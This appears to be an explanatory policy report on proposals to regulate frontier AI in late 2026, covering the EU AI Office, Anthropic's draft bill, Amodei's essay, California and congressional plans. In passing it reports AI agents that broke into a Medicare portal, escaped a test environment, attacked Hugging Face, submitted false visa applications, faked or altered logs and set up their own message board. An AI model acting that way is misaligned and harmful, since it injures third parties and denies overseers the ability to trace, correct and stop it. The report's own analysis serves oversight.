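OpenAI had recorded its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal by 12 August. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, the company owed the AI Office a report by 17 August, more than three weeks before it wrote to Australia. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI sent one. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not explicitly require the harm to occur in Europe. But the Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if that risk exists "at Union level", which helps to explain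 why it keeps asking whether the EU was affected.

### Who would investigate

After an incident, the company reports what happened and investigates itself. GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share the lessons with each other. A company that misunderstands its own failure can therefore unintentionally mislead the Commission in its report.

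The Commission can correct for this by appointing independent experts under Article 92, but it is not required to, and their task is to evaluate a model. A model may behave well in a December evaluation even though its developer ignored three warnings in the summer. To learn about those warnings, the Commission would have to request internal messages and logs under Article 91.

The Commission may also struggle to find experts, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked with the companies that build them. It must take into account any contract that a candidate has had with a developer in the past 12 months, though it can still appoint someone with such a contract.

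The AI Office is small. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for early enforcement, counted only about 35 people working on enforcement and said they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Even if they did, they could read little of the records that OpenAI is using its own models to search.

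In June the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to help it, as the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced. Most of them work in universities. The panel contributed questions to the requests about the break-ins, and it can formally alert the Commission to a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation. On 9 October it held a special meeting about loss of control and about AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

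Acting against American companies would still be politically risky even with more staff. When the Commission announced an 890-million-euro fine against Google under a different law in the summer, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American firms and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably afford a fine. An order to withdraw a leading model would hurt them more, but it would also cut off European businesses that rely on the model and be much more likely to provoke Washington.

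## Proposals to give authorities more power

On paper, the European Commission can examine a frontier model's internals and make its developer withdraw it. No American authority has a comparable power specific to AI. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei, the governor of California and members of Congress all proposed stronger oversight, but none of their plans had become law by early December. The plans differ most on how dangerous a model must be before someone other than its developer can stop it.

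### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published details of a draft federal law that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. The company says the draft puts the Advanced AI Framework it published in June into legal language. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft's main requirements are that developers test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department.

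A model would count as frontier if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The European Union uses the same threshold. According to Baker Botts, the June framework would also have covered only developers with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. It is unclear whether the draft keeps that limit, which would exempt most small companies.

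Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer and its models. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the draft would have to tell the department within 72 hours. According to the Russian site iXBT, the 72 hours run from the end of the assessment. On that reading, an evaluator who found the danger in the first week of an eight-week assessment would not have to report it until 72 hours after the assessment ended.

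To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than a billion dollars in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. No other federal agency or official could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use. Anthropic's proposal would probably have ruled out the action the government had just taken against the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

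The draft would also override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* points out that in June Anthropic had said that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as a strong law. The lawyer Charlie Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill.

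Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to critics within days. He said the company would make it clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. The blogger thezvi quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and considers it inadequate.

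### Amodei's essay of 30 November

Six weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a much stricter federal law. He set out five principles for it and left the drafting to others.

Under his plan, developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would have to test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. They would also test each developer's security by trying to steal its model weights and technical secrets.

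Embedded evaluators, who could be officials or licensed specialists, would work inside every frontier company with the same access as employees. Amodei compares this to bank supervision, in which examiners see a bank's internal records as well as its published accounts.

Anthropic has already tried a voluntary version. It let METR review internal data and interview staff, and METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi's response to the November essay, says developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A law on embedded evaluators would need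 to settle who decides disputes over access, because evaluators, like bank examiners, would learn much less if the company they were examining chose which files to show them.

Amodei's most unusual principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. He thinks letting a model build its successor without human involvement is dangerous, and he says today's models can't do this but may be able to soon. Developers would therefore have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to help develop future frontier models. Work on safety would probably be exempt. An agency could lengthen the wait.

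Under a 90-day wait, a model that a developer finished on 1 March could not work on its successor until 30 May. The developer could keep using older models in the meantime. The wait would limit the developer to about four rounds of self-improvement a year, however fast training became. It would also give people time to study each model before it helped develop the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself.

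The rule would be hard to enforce. Amodei does not define "significantly more capable", so a developer might release a series of small improvements and claim that none of them triggered the wait. Officials would also need to know which model wrote which parts of the code for its successor. Only an embedded evaluator with access to the company's internal records could check this.

Finally, Amodei wants a qualified agency to set capability thresholds and the safeguards required for models above each one. He suggests the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI. The agency could block "the training or deployment" of a model that passed a threshold without the required safeguards, according to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that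 he prefers this to a cap on computing power but proposes no specific thresholds.

### How the draft and the essay differ on stopping a model

| | Draft bill, October | Essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A government agency, following a defined administrative process |
| On what grounds | An imminent risk of catastrophe from one of three sources | An unacceptable risk, or capabilities that have outgrown the safeguards |
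| What officials can block | Release or use | Training, internal use and release |
| What happens to state laws | Federal law overrides several of them | Federal law sets a minimum, and states can go further in most areas |

If testers found that a new model could break into well-defended company networks, and its developer guarded the weights poorly, the October draft would require the government to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. It could hardly do so without evidence that someone was about to steal or misuse the model. The essay's principles would instead put most of the burden of proof on the developer, and would let the agency block the model until the developer improved its security.

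Cimino's reply explains part of the difference. He said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted and the company was still working out whether ideas such as pacing could become law. But the June framework already dealt with blocking models, so unfinished work does not explain the high threshold in October. Anthropic may have thought that a modest bill had a better chance in a Republican Congress. By the time Amodei published his essay, the Democrats had won the midterm elections, which made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

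Legislators had Anthropic's weaker terms in legal language six weeks before its chief executive outlined stronger ones. This order matters for negotiations because a company that opposes tougher rules can now cite the October draft and ask why Congress should go further than Anthropic itself proposed.

### California's recommendations

California's plan is closer to Amodei's essay than to Anthropic's bill. Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations on 18 November, drawn up with the advice of a group that included Gillian Hadfield, who studies the regulation of AI at Johns Hopkins University, and Rob Reich, a former adviser to the American AI safety institute. According to the governor's announcement in Random Lengths News, they would:

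- let the state set baseline safety standards, which under present law developers largely write for themselves;
- require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment;
- widen incident reporting;
- make companies prepare a verified way to shut down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- give the state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

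The requirement to prepare for a shutdown could be as useful as the power to order one. OpenAI's agents had improvised their own message board and tried to alter logs, so a company might struggle to tell whether it had stopped every copy of an agent. A drill would let the company test its shutdown procedure before an emergency.

The announcement does not define an emergency or set a level for the cap. Legislators would have to do both, and a new governor takes office in January 2027. A shutdown order would affect customers far beyond California, because a developer in San Francisco serves customers everywhere with the same model. That would help the state protect people elsewhere, but strengthen the argument that California was regulating interstate commerce, which is a federal matter.

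### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, spent months negotiating the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to the Institute for Law & AI. They published it as a discussion draft, which invites comments before a bill is formally introduced. The main duties would fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as McGuireWoods explains. In return, the draft would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

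The draft would also establish CAISI, as the testing centre was then called, in law and give it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. That is about ten times its yearly funding in 2026. The transparency and audit duties would expire at the same time as the limits on the states unless Congress renewed them, so neither side would have to accept a permanent loss.

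Trahan and Obernolte also introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House that summer. It would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Its incident rules go further than California's. Developers would have 72 hours to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if no one was injured. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that any escape from a test environment would count as a loss of control, though officials could act only on large events.

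Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar drafted a bill on catastrophic risks. They had not released the text by 10 September, when Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on it. Newsquawk (2026) later relayed a report by the news service Punchbowl that the senators had been close to an agreement, but disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. It is unclear from the headline whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill.

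A narrower bipartisan bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would make developers disclose how they train their models and what data they use, according to Axios. Some legislators want much stronger measures. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna called for certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency.

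Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 lapses. The new Democratic majorities will probably be less willing to override state laws. To enact a bill, they will still need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down.

### GovAI's recommendations on incidents

A power to stop a dangerous model helps only if officials know about the danger. In a September policy brief for GovAI, Zaheed Kara recommends reporting near misses, independently investigating serious cases, and improving attribution, meaning more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to whoever runs it. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. The Philadelphia police received an anonymous murder tip. If the agents had carried traceable identifiers, victims could have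 called the right company at once. An agent that fakes its logs might also try to remove its identifier, so investigators would still need other evidence, such as records of network traffic.

An investigation would lead to a plan for fixing the failure, and officials would check that the developer carried it out. The lessons would then be shared with the whole industry. Anthropic found its first three break-ins because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search its own records. But UK AISI let agents use the open internet from 25 July, four days after that announcement, and the agents acted against real people. To prevent this, the lessons would have had to arrive within days, and a full investigation takes much longer. An early warning about open internet access, with the detailed findings to follow, would have been more useful.

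### Two incidents as a test

The 20 false visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted did little damage. The attack on Hugging Face was much more serious, but it caused no known deaths or injuries. The table shows what each plan would probably have required. The answers for the October draft assume that it defines a reportable incident as California does, since much of its language is based on California's.

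| Proposal | Visa applications | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's October draft | No report, investigation or halt | Report arguable, because agents faked logs; no special investigation; a halt only if a judge found a catastrophe imminent |
| Amodei's November essay | Report only if the incident was "serious"; embedded evaluators could investigate; halt unlikely | Public report; embedded evaluators could investigate; an agency could block further training or internal use |
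| California's recommendations | Report depends on how far the state widens the rules; no halt | Report likely; the state could order a shutdown if it declared an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act | Report arguable, as a loss of control; no halt | Report within 72 hours; a halt only if officials judged the danger large enough |
| GovAI's recommendations | Report, at least as a near miss; an independent investigation unlikely | Report and independent investigation; no power to halt |

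A halt order would not have stopped the attack, which ended on 13 July, because OpenAI did not discover its agents' role until 20 July. An order could only have prevented further tests. To stop the attack, an authority would have needed to hear about the agents' first escape onto the internet on 26 May. The FRONTIER Act and GovAI's recommendations come closest to requiring a report at that stage. Embedded evaluators could also have helped by raising the alarm when the company's own staff did not.

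The October draft would probably not have allowed a halt even in late July. Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might take over much of the internet. A judge might well accept that danger as foreseeable but would have difficulty calling it imminent.

The visa case is harder to judge, because a halt would have been disproportionate and an investigation might have found only a badly designed test. A short report would have been enough, but only GovAI's approach would clearly have required one, because the other plans depend on how legislators define words such as "serious" and "control".

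### Regulatory capture and the cost to small firms

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, is the best-known critic of Anthropic's proposals. In October 2025 he accused the company of "regulatory capture", which means shaping regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. In August 2026 he compared federal pre-release testing of models to the DMV, the office where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in line while China moved ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

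To illustrate his argument about costs, suppose that audits, risk reports and compliance staff cost every developer $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the rule because it would keep the start-up out of the market.

Sacks focuses on the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in Anthropic's draft. On 30 November he said that developers of today's leading models use about 10<sup>27</sup>, a hundred times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He thinks the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Amodei replies that the regulation Anthropic supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies", as quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario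 Amodei* (2026).

Sacks is right that a fixed threshold catches more companies every year as computing gets cheaper. But Anthropic's June framework would exempt a start-up with little revenue and a modest research budget, however large its model was. The company also proposed reviewing the thresholds every year and eventually replacing them with tests of capability, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Putting the June limits into the bill would answer most of the objection about small firms, but it would also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model.

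Critics of the November essay said that Anthropic wanted the law to hold back its rivals. According to Amodei, American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up much of a company's lead. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

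A compulsory wait would mostly hurt whichever company was ahead, because the others could catch up in the meantime, so it would help Anthropic only when Anthropic was behind. The terms that most clearly serve the company are in the October draft. They would protect it from another order like the one in June and replace several state laws with one federal standard. Anthropic's interest in the proposals doesn't make them wrong, but legislators have good reason to take advice on them from people who don't work for a developer.

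Capture could also happen through the evaluators, since many of them have worked with the companies they would assess. In June Anthropic proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, so that a company could not choose a lenient one. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the auditors remained independent of the companies they audit.

Critics also point out that an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei would address this by combining domestic rules with tighter export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. He puts the American lead at six to 12 months at most in most cases, so a long delay would be risky if the controls failed. A wait of 60 to 90 days between generations would use up part of that lead each time, unless Chinese developers also slowed down.

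### Arbitrary orders and high thresholds

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but never addresses how to control the officials who could switch it off. The June order lends this objection some support, because Lutnick acted without a hearing and on a disputed legal basis. CAISSI, the agency that Amodei would trust to block models, is part of Lutnick's department.

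In October, Anthropic proposed requiring a judge's approval. Officials would have to present evidence, and the developer could dispute it before losing its product. This need not be slow, because judges can issue temporary orders within hours when necessary. The harder problem is that a judge would have to assess technical and perhaps classified evidence about a model that few people had examined. In November, Amodei proposed a defined administrative process but did not describe one. A law could let an agency stop a model for a few days and require a court to approve anything longer.

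Other critics think the October draft would make it too hard to stop a model. Mother Jones points out that the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that AI-powered fraud would not count. Baker Botts observes that no incident the companies have disclosed came near the thresholds of a billion dollars in damage or 50 casualties. If the power had existed throughout 2026, officials might never have been able to use it.

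A high threshold is easier to defend for shutting down a model than for milder measures. Hundreds of millions of people may depend on a model, along with hospitals and the security teams that protected themselves with Fable 5. For a smaller danger, an authority could order a company to add a safeguard, pause one kind of test or pay a fine. In June Anthropic proposed fines tied to a developer's global revenue (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). An order to pause cyber tests until OpenAI had secured its network would have been a proportionate response to the escape in May, and people could have kept using ChatGPT.
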